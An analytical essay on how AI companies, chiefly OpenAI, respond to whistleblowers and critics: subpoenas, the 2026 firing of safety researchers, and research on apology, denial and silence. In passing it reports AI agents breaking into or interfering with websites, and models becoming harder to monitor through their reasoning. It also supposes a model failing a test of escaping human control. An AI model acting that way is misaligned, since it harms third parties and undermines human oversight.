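The agreements were poor evidence that AI is dangerous, since a company might want to stop former staff from criticising it whether or not its product was dangerous. But before May 2024, an outsider might have reasoned that conditions at OpenAI were probably fine, because hundreds of people had left and hardly any had complained. Once outsiders learned that leavers had signed a promise not to complain, they could infer very little from the lack of complaints.

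### The subpoenas of 2025

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In 2025 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, was trying to restructure as a for-profit company, and Elon Musk was suing it. Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It had also helped draft SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

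*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin waited until California's governor had signed SB 53 to tell the full story on X in October. He wrote that OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it.

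Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the subpoenas were a routine part of the lawsuit. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was backing it. He added that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job, and that the law firm's contractor had phoned Calvin to arrange a time.

Kwon also published the nine requests in Calvin's subpoena, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #15*. Most concern Musk or his attempt to buy OpenAI, which supports Kwon's explanation. But the fifth, for all of Encode's funders, and the sixth, for all documents about OpenAI's governance, don't mention Musk. The seventh is for everything about SB 53 and gives Musk's involvement as one example. Kwon said lawyers normally start with the word "all" and then negotiate a narrower request. Calvin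 says OpenAI never replied to his objection. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges and that Calvin's side refused to answer some requests.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, listed three other groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed: the Midas Project, Eko and LASST. Kwon's explanation fits them less well because none had filed a brief in the Musk case, though all three, like Encode, had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of these groups, so he was not neutral. He thought OpenAI was either searching for anything it could use or deliberately intimidating people, and that either way critics would have to pay for lawyers.

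Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, received a subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. It didn't mention SB 53. Johnston said that complying would have meant listing practically every journalist, congressional office and former OpenAI employee he had talked to about the restructuring. Kwon replied that the Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to the plan, which raised questions about who was paying for its campaign. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him if it had asked.

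The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them. Mowshowitz found this believable but thought Kwon had undermined it by defending the requests after critics had pointed out how broad they were. The demands could be intimidating whatever OpenAI intended, because a group with three employees faces much the same stress and legal work either way.

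Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the subpoenas. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" and thought OpenAI should take part in debates about regulation, but he warned that it could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". He compared the subpoenas with the exit agreements, which he considered the company's most serious crisis until then, and praised Kokotajlo as "genuinely heroic".

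In 2024 OpenAI had apologised and changed its contracts. This time Kwon did neither, and the company had little left to withdraw because the period for gathering evidence in the lawsuit was already over. The publicity can't have helped SB 53 pass, because the governor had signed it before Calvin posted. Calvin had kept quiet to avoid distracting from the bill, so legislators debated a whistleblower law without hearing the full story of how OpenAI had treated one of the bill's advocates.

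Krietzberg describes Calvin's post as viral, but that word could apply to a post with a tiny fraction of the views that Jacob Coxon's resignation drew. Calvin's complaint also concerned OpenAI's conduct, not the dangers of its technology, so someone who believed it would have a reason to distrust the company but no new reason to expect an AI catastrophe.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers fired around the start of October 2026 all worked on AI safety. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

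The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information" and broken "the trust essential to our work" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The researchers replied on 8 October by publishing a four-page letter to the company's safety committees. The next morning OpenAI posted that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

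OpenAI has not publicly explained what each person did. The table lists the reasons the researchers say the company gave them, with the researchers' replies. The last column lists records that could help settle each dispute.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" | His messages to METR and the rules in force when he sent them |
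| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, and he believed senior staff supported his work | The material he shared and his messages with executives |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and opened one sensitive email by accident | Her requests to IT and the log of what she opened |

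Neither side has published such records. Korbak said on X that OpenAI put nothing in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told *Fortune* that it had found a "pattern of misconduct", but gave no dates or examples. The researchers describe permissions and conversations that outsiders can't check. METR, which presumably has copies of what Korbak sent it, declined to comment.

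OpenAI may be keeping quiet for innocent reasons. Employers often avoid discussing individual employees, and describing a leak can reveal more of what leaked. The researchers may also still be bound by confidentiality. So the lack of documents is not much evidence for either account.

The two accounts may be less contradictory than they look. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still developing its policies during it. Someone could break a rule in good faith under those conditions. The main disagreement is then whether the rules were clear at the time, as OpenAI says, or whether the company applied new standards to old conduct. OpenAI could answer this by publishing the dated policies, even if it kept the details of each case private.

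The three also deny leaking information for a 1 September article in *The Information* about techniques that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. At present, researchers can partly check what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Korbak and colleagues say the article damaged their effort to get several companies to limit models that can't be checked this way. They also say coworkers were passing round a rumour about a memo to the board, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

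OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. A reader who knows about that case might see a pattern of retaliation, or consistent enforcement of the company's secrecy rules. The number of dismissals can't show which is right, but it would help to know whether OpenAI also fires product staff for similar breaches.

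### Did the firings backfire?

The firings brought the three researchers far more attention than they had before. They had not been campaigning publicly against OpenAI, and they say they didn't tell the press they had been fired. A week later, national news organisations were reporting their views on monitoring AI models. If OpenAI fired them to keep those views quiet, it failed, though it says it was only enforcing its rules.

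The researchers recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company, make sure its models' reasoning can still be monitored, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with all three recommendations. NPR reports that the memo went out on 7 October, the day before the researchers posted their letter on X, so the public reaction to the letter can't have prompted it.

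Agreeing required little new from OpenAI, since Altman had already promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access, but it gave outsiders a standard for judging the company later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said publicly that models were becoming harder to monitor, or roughly that, so readers had reason to believe it even without the firings.

The timing did more damage. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI's president had signed a voluntary White House safety accord two days before the firings. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent evaluator or auditor. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. Koch and his co-authors help whistleblowers, and their argument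 depends on the reasons the researchers gave for being fired, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right about all three researchers, its remaining staff still need to know what they may tell an evaluator.

Koch and his co-authors also used the dispute to remind readers of other incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into or interfered with websites, including a German-language wiki and an Australian health service. They say OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. This may be the most useful kind of attention for critics, because readers can check whether a website was attacked but not what happened in Korbak's meeting with the head of safety.

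The known response in Congress was the letter from twenty House Democrats asking Altman to protect whistleblowers. SB 53 probably would not have protected the three for talking to METR, because it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. The firings therefore gave legislators an example of a gap in the law, but as of mid-October they had not led to any new legal protection.

### What other companies have done

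The best-documented disputes involve OpenAI, which has had several critics willing to talk, including one who risked a fortune to do so. This doesn't mean OpenAI treats critics worse than its rivals do, because disputes that critics keep quiet about mostly go unrecorded.

Transformer reported that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that usually threatens legal action. AIWI had campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and had asked the company's employees whether they supported internal channels for raising concerns. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, said the group was comfortable with its legal position but had lost time and energy that it would rather have spent working with the company.

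Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. That was sensible because he wanted the policy published, but it protected the company from public backlash. It also means that outsiders cannot read the letter or ask the company for its side. The incident is some evidence that AI companies use legal threats against outside groups, but not of how often they do so.

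Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, was public but not about AI safety. After she published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, Meta staff attacked the book online. Meta then enforced a clause in her contract that stopped her promoting it. At a London event some months later, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook, and gestured to the writer Cory Doctorow to answer instead. The audience could see that she had been silenced and probably felt some sympathy for her, but they didn't hear her answers.

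Companies also differ in the rules they publish. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored companies out of 10 on whether their secrecy agreements leave staff free to report safety problems. According to AIWI, Anthropic scored 10, and OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. The scores don't show whether a company punishes anyone or follows its own policy. OpenAI had published a ban on retaliation two years before its dispute with Korbak and his colleagues.

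### AI professionals and the public

Most of the recorded reactions come from people who work on AI or write about it. Many had followed OpenAI for years and already knew the people involved, so their anger is a poor guide to how many other Americans noticed.

Their judgements often concerned specific conduct rather than the company as a whole. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, praised some of its safety research in 2025 but objected to "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who often disagrees with safety advocates, said the published requests didn't support Kwon's account. Howard had no obvious wish to defend Encode, so his criticism is more informative than a similar comment from one of its allies. But Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that describing the tactics as "scorched-earth" was "extremely hyperbolic".

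These comments are not a fair sample even of AI professionals. Calvin chose many of them to answer Kwon. Mowshowitz, who was also very critical of OpenAI, added others. People at OpenAI who thought the subpoenas were reasonable had little to gain by joining an argument on X.

The wider public may have reacted less because it already had little trust in AI companies, and people who expect bad behavior learn little from another example of it. AI researchers who thought OpenAI was unusually open to criticism, as Korbak and his colleagues say they did, could lose much more trust. OpenAI also depends on researchers to build its models, so a small loss of trust among them could matter more to the company than a larger loss among voters.

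A pollster could have tested this by describing the firings to half of a random sample, then asking everyone how much they trusted OpenAI and how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. The pollster could also have given some of that half only OpenAI's explanation and others only the researchers', to measure how much each explanation affected the answers.

### Did the pressure keep staff quiet?

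A company can lose the argument in public and still frighten its employees, who could lose their salaries and shares. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Readers might have felt sorry for him, but a colleague might have stopped answering METR's emails.

Vague explanations could make staff even more cautious. If OpenAI had said exactly which message broke which rule, other staff could avoid sending similar messages and carry on with the rest of their work. Without that information, a cautious employee may avoid outside researchers altogether. Korbak and colleagues complain that everyone is "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI's silence could therefore lose it public support and make its staff more careful, whether or not it intended either.

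The three researchers are not neutral witnesses to their former colleagues' feelings, and OpenAI says it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. But there was other evidence of fear inside the company before they lost their jobs. All four people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter while working at OpenAI did so anonymously, less than three weeks after Altman dropped the threat to people's shares. Neel Nanda, then and now at Google DeepMind, signed under his own name. In August 2024, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly advanced AI, according to Fortune (2024). He also said the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what researchers could publish. Achiam, a senior employee, thought a mild public criticism might endanger his career.

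An October 2026 survey by the Movchan Agency suggests that fear of speaking up is common across the AI industry. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity.

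The question behind the 82% figure covered concerns about a product's accuracy or abilities as well as its safety, so an engineer who once let a colleague's exaggerated sales claim pass would count. People who kept quiet in one meeting may also have raised the problem elsewhere. The survey can't show that the firings made staff more fearful, because that would require an earlier survey with the same question. It does suggest that AI workers deciding whether to speak worry about money and future jobs, which were at stake in the disputes over exit agreements and dismissals.

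Earlier disputes had evidently not frightened every OpenAI employee into silence. In July 2026, 394 of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. But senior executives signed it too, so supporting it was much safer than accusing the company of misconduct.

The later careers of the "Right to Warn" signatories should also reassure anyone who fears being blacklisted. Of the seven who gave their names, Nanda still leads a research team at DeepMind, and Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton runs an AI research nonprofit, and Kokotajlo runs a forecasting group. However, all seven had skills in great demand, and several found work at organisations that value concern about AI risk. An administrator or a junior engineer might not have the same choices.

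Companies already have better evidence than any outside survey can provide about whether employees are deterred from raising concerns. Koch wants them to publish how often employees use internal channels to raise concerns and what happens afterwards. OpenAI had not agreed to do this when Transformer asked about the idea. Its figures for the months before and after October 2026 could show whether reports fell after the firings. A fall would not necessarily mean that employees were deterred, because reports also fall when a company fixes the problems that people were complaining about.

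## Which company replies raise or lower trust in a warning?

A company usually does best to apologise when accused of a mistake and to deny an accusation of dishonesty, at least until someone establishes what happened. That advice comes from experiments about a job applicant and a fictional chief executive, none of which involved AI. They measured trust in the accused and rarely measured whether people believed the accuser.

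Trust in a company and belief in its critic can change independently. If an insider says that an AI company skipped a safety test, and the company admits it and apologises, readers know that the insider was right, but some may trust the company more than if it had said nothing. If the company had instead denied the claim convincingly, other readers might have kept using its products while still suspecting that the claim was true.

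### Matching the reply to the blame

The communication researcher Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory, which advises organisations to choose a reply based on how much the public holds them responsible. People blame an organisation least when it looks like the victim of something such as a natural disaster or a false rumour. They blame it somewhat more for an accident such as a technical fault, and most for misconduct or harm it could have prevented. A history of similar crises or of treating people badly adds to the blame, so an accident can do as much damage as misconduct.

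The organisation can then deny that there is a real crisis, play down the harm or its own control over events, or try to rebuild trust with an apology or compensation. The more the public blames it, the more responsibility it should accept. It can also remind people of its good work, as Anthropic did when it mentioned its safeguards after Coxon resigned, but Coombs recommends this only as a supplement. He also warns against apologising too readily, because people may think the problem is worse than they thought before. In his guidelines, reproduced in *Situational crisis communication theory*, he adds that mixing denial with an apology weakens a company's response.

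Parts of this advice conflict for an AI company. An insider's warning is what Coombs calls a "challenge", a charge that the organisation is behaving wrongly, and he recommends denying challenges when possible. But under the theory, organisations with a bad reputation should accept more responsibility, and few Americans trust the people who run AI companies.

A company's choice of reply seems to matter much less to its reputation than how much people blame it. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined 35 investigations from 24 studies. The correlation with reputation was −0.54 for responsibility and 0.23 for the response. Squaring these figures shows that responsibility can account for about 29% of the variation in reputation, and the response for about 5%.

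Coombs accepted in *Reflections on a meta-analysis* that his theory has limits and that other approaches sometimes give better advice. The low figure for responses may partly reflect the method, since participants in such studies typically read a short statement once, while a real company can repeat its case for months. Ma and Zhan's figures also concern only reputation, so they don't measure how much a reply changes people's belief in a critic.

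### Apology or denial?

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 business students to imagine hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that people at her last firm said she had filed a return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either took responsibility and promised not to do it again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

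An apology generally worked better when she was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of cheating. This pattern held for the students' ratings of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not for their ratings of her competence or a general measure of their willingness to take a risk on her.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how people judge character. Most people think that a competent accountant can make a mistake, so admitting one does little harm to her reputation and a promise to improve helps a lot. But they think that only a dishonest accountant cheats, so a confession convinces them that she is dishonest and a promise to behave better doesn't help much.

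In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by a state accountancy board that had audited the applicant's files. Trust was higher on every measure when the board cleared her. Students trusted her more if she had apologised and was found guilty, or had denied the charge and was found innocent. But on most measures, they trusted a guilty applicant who had falsely denied cheating almost as much as one who had confessed. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and want managers to reward honesty more. An unscrupulous company could instead conclude that it has little to lose by lying.

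The students were judging a person, but apology and denial also seem to work best for organisations, according to *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery*, which compared six ways to regain customers' trust.

Critics can often describe the same event as incompetence or as dishonesty. Someone who says that OpenAI's engineers failed to secure the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in is questioning the company's competence, while someone who says that executives knew the test wasn't secure and ran it anyway is questioning its integrity. These experiments suggest that an apology would help against the first charge and hurt against the second. They are less useful for deciding how to respond to a forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030, because the forecast alone doesn't accuse a company of either failing and no board can rule on it yet.

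### Refusing to comment

People often judge a company's silence as harshly as the wrong reply. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) showed 241 students in Singapore news reports about a fictional chief executive who had persuaded his employees to accept a 10% pay cut by promising to give up some of his shares. Anonymous insiders then told a newspaper that he had received the shares anyway, because his contract didn't allow the company to take them back. In one version the insiders said he hadn't known about this restriction when he made the promise, and in the other they said he had.

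The table shows the students' average ratings of his integrity, with higher numbers meaning more integrity.

| The chief executive's reply | Insiders said he hadn't known | Insiders said he had known |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted receiving the shares and apologised | 4.70 | 2.27 |
| Denied it and said employee representatives were misrepresenting him | 3.99 | 2.81 |
| Refused to comment for legal reasons | 3.60 | 2.49 |

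Across the two versions, refusing to comment did worse than the better reply and about as badly as the worse one. The disadvantage was clearest when the insiders alleged only ignorance, but when they alleged deceit, the difference between silence and denial was small enough that it could be due to chance. The students rated his refusal slightly above the middle of a seven-point scale of legitimacy, but apparently still held it against him.

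Ferrin and colleagues think this happens because people tend to accept a claim as they take it in, and reject it later only if they have time and a reason to. A company that says nothing gives them no reason to reject the claim.

This experiment resembles an insider disclosure more closely than the job interview does, but it didn't measure whether students believed the insiders. When the insiders alleged ignorance, the chief executive received his highest rating by apologising, which confirmed their story. This suggests that people can believe a critic and still trust the person accused. His denial also attacked his accusers, so the experiment can't show whether a plain denial would have earned a higher or lower rating.

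### Announcing bad news first

Psychologists call revealing your own wrongdoing before anyone else can "stealing thunder". Many experiments have found that people think better of someone who does this. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) ran six more to test what a confession should contain. In the main one, 201 Canadian students read that a politician's team had accepted a donation from a banned source. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician, who in some versions also explained why he was confessing or how his team had found the problem.

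When the researchers combined all six experiments, either explanation made the person who confessed seem more trustworthy and credible, though no more expert. A company could therefore explain how it found a fault without waiting until it knows everything about it. The experiments were about individuals such as politicians and doctors, so the benefit for a company may differ.

Suspicion can cancel the benefit of disclosing bad news before others do. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that early disclosure helped an organisation only when participants weren't explicitly aware that its message was meant to persuade them. About a quarter of Americans think AI leaders warn of extinction to make their products look powerful. These people could also see an AI company's disclosure that its model is dangerous as advertising, so the company may gain nothing with them by reporting the danger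 first.

*Softening the blow* (2013) found that announcing bad news first helped only companies with a poor reputation. In *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, companies that disclosed bad news first earned more trust if they had a good reputation than if they had a bad one. These findings are compatible, because the first study compares a company that discloses its own problem with one that lets somebody else reveal it, while the second result compares companies with different reputations. A disliked company can gain by disclosing first and still earn less trust than a respected one. The Dutch experiment also found that disclosing first worked better than waiting when a product had caused harm.

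After an insider posts a warning, the company can still be the first to disclose further facts. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026, when it disclosed whose AI was responsible for a break-in that Hugging Face had already reported without knowing the source.

### Attacking the critic or explaining a dismissal

*Building trust by tearing others down* (Kennedy and Schweitzer, 2018) reports five studies in which accusing someone of unethical behaviour reduced trust in that person. It also raised trust in the accuser, as long as observers thought the accuser wanted to defend moral standards and had no ulterior motive. This gain in trust also depended on whether the accuser had behaved the same way and whether the accusation turned out to be true.

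An insider who accuses a company may therefore gain trust, unless the audience suspects fear marketing or another selfish motive. A company that accuses the insider in return might damage the insider's reputation, but it probably wouldn't gain much trust because its own interest is so obvious. Kennedy and Schweitzer studied individuals, so applying their results to companies is an inference.

Investors, at least, don't seem to be reassured when companies attack whistleblowers or deny their allegations. According to the University of Georgia, share prices fall immediately when the mainstream media report a whistleblower's allegations of financial misconduct, even if the company angrily denies them. The effect is measurable for two years. Accounting Today's *Stock Prices Fall After Whistleblowers Report Fraud* quotes one of the researchers, Shiva Rajgopal, as saying that companies commonly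 question whistleblowers' sanity but that investors don't share that view.

A lower share price doesn't prove that investors believe the whistleblower, because they may be worried about lawsuits and bad publicity. Journalists probably also report the more plausible allegations, and the later losses could come from the misconduct itself.

A company may reduce public sympathy for a critic more by giving a reason other than the warning for firing them than by insulting them. In the Chinese experiment described earlier, people supported a government critic less after reading that a court had convicted the critic of tax evasion. An AI company that says it fired a researcher for leaking could have the same effect, especially among people who trust the company, though this would not show that the researcher's warning was wrong.

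### Agreement, evidence and outside review

A company can agree with its critic without apologising. Anthropic's leaders largely accepted Coxon's view of the danger but didn't say the company had done anything wrong, so the experiments on apology are little help in predicting how people would react. The leaders' agreement persuaded some of Coxon's readers and made others more suspicious.

A company can instead release records or let an outsider examine them. The best evidence for this approach comes from Kim and colleagues' second experiment, in which an accountancy board's ruling affected every measure of trust in the applicant. The board was an official body with no apparent stake in the outcome. Readers would have less reason to believe a reviewer whom the company chose, paid and could dismiss.

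No experiment seems to have varied a company's reply to a whistleblower and then asked people whether they believed the whistleblower. Cinceoglu (2026) came close with two experiments on greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental record. One varied whether the accusation came from a whistleblower or a watchdog, and the other varied the company's response, but both were about the company's image and investors' behaviour. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) did measure belief in whistleblowers. Investigators judged anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones, but the experiment tested ways of communicating with whistleblowers rather than companies' replies.

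### One invented case and four replies

Suppose an AI company fires a safety researcher for sharing confidential files. The next day she writes that managers released a model after it failed a test of whether it would try to escape human control. The table predicts how three readers would respond to four possible company replies, but none of these twelve predictions has been tested.

| The company's reply | Reader who trusts the company | Undecided reader | Reader who distrusts the company |
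|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss former staff | Assumes there is a legal reason and hardly changes their mind | Leans towards believing her | Treats the silence as a confession |
| Denies the claim and calls her a rule-breaker | Believes the company and thinks less of her | Has doubts about both sides and moves little | Believes her more and sees intimidation |
| Says staff misread the test, apologises and withdraws the model | Believes her about the test and forgives the company | Believes her and may trust the company more than if it had kept quiet | Believes her and suspects that the mistake was deliberate |
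| Publishes the test records and gives an outside reviewer full access | Expects the reviewer to clear the company | Mostly accepts what the reviewer finds | Asks who chose the reviewer, and may accept the findings if the reviewer is independent |

An invented example shows why the replies could affect an undecided reader so differently. Of 100 companies that did release a model after it failed the test, 40 refuse to comment, 45 deny doing so, 10 admit it and 5 open their records. Of 100 companies facing a false claim, 25 refuse to comment, 50 deny the claim and 25 open their records.

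A reader who accepts these numbers might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the researcher is right. If the company refused to comment, that chance would rise to 62%, because 40 of the 65 silent companies are guilty. A denial would lower it only to 47%, because guilty companies deny the claim almost as often as innocent ones. Opening the records would lower it to 17% even before the reviewer reported, because few guilty companies would take the risk.

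Real people may give a bare denial more weight than this. Before the study of the chief executive, Ferrin and colleagues ran a version of the job interview. In a small pilot group, the applicant's average integrity rating fell from 4.9 to 2.9 when students heard an unproven claim that she had cheated. In a separate group that also heard her deny it, the average was 4.4. The groups weren't directly comparable, but the denial seems to have restored much of the lost trust without any supporting evidence.

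These predictions would not carry over to a bare forecast that AI might kill everyone by 2030, because no test record could settle it.

### What a company may be unable to say

A company may have good reasons not to give the most persuasive reply. For example, it might owe a former employee privacy even when she is criticising it in public. It could ask her permission to release the records of her dismissal. If she refused, that would be only weak evidence about whether the company had treated her fairly, because people can have personal reasons for keeping such records private.

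Test records may also contain trade secrets, or details that would help someone bypass a model's safeguards. The company could show the records privately to a reviewer who publishes only the conclusions. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, which is still easier than trusting a company to judge itself.

Lawsuits create tension between a company's lawyers and its communication teams. According to *How to tell the crisis*, communication specialists recommend quick, full disclosure, but companies hesitate because they fear the legal consequences. Ferrin and colleagues point out that silence may help to win a case but damage the accused party's reputation. Explaining that the law requires silence may not solve the problem, since the chief executive in their experiment gave that explanation and still did badly.

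The company may also have been right to fire the researcher. An apology for firing her would then be false, and in Kim and colleagues' second experiment, innocent people who apologised did worse than those who denied the charge. But if the company truthfully says she broke the rules, many people will see this as an attack on a whistleblower. The company could publish the confidentiality rule with the date it took effect, and ask the reviewer to report separately on the safety test. Readers might then conclude both that the company had good grounds to fire her and that she was right about the model.
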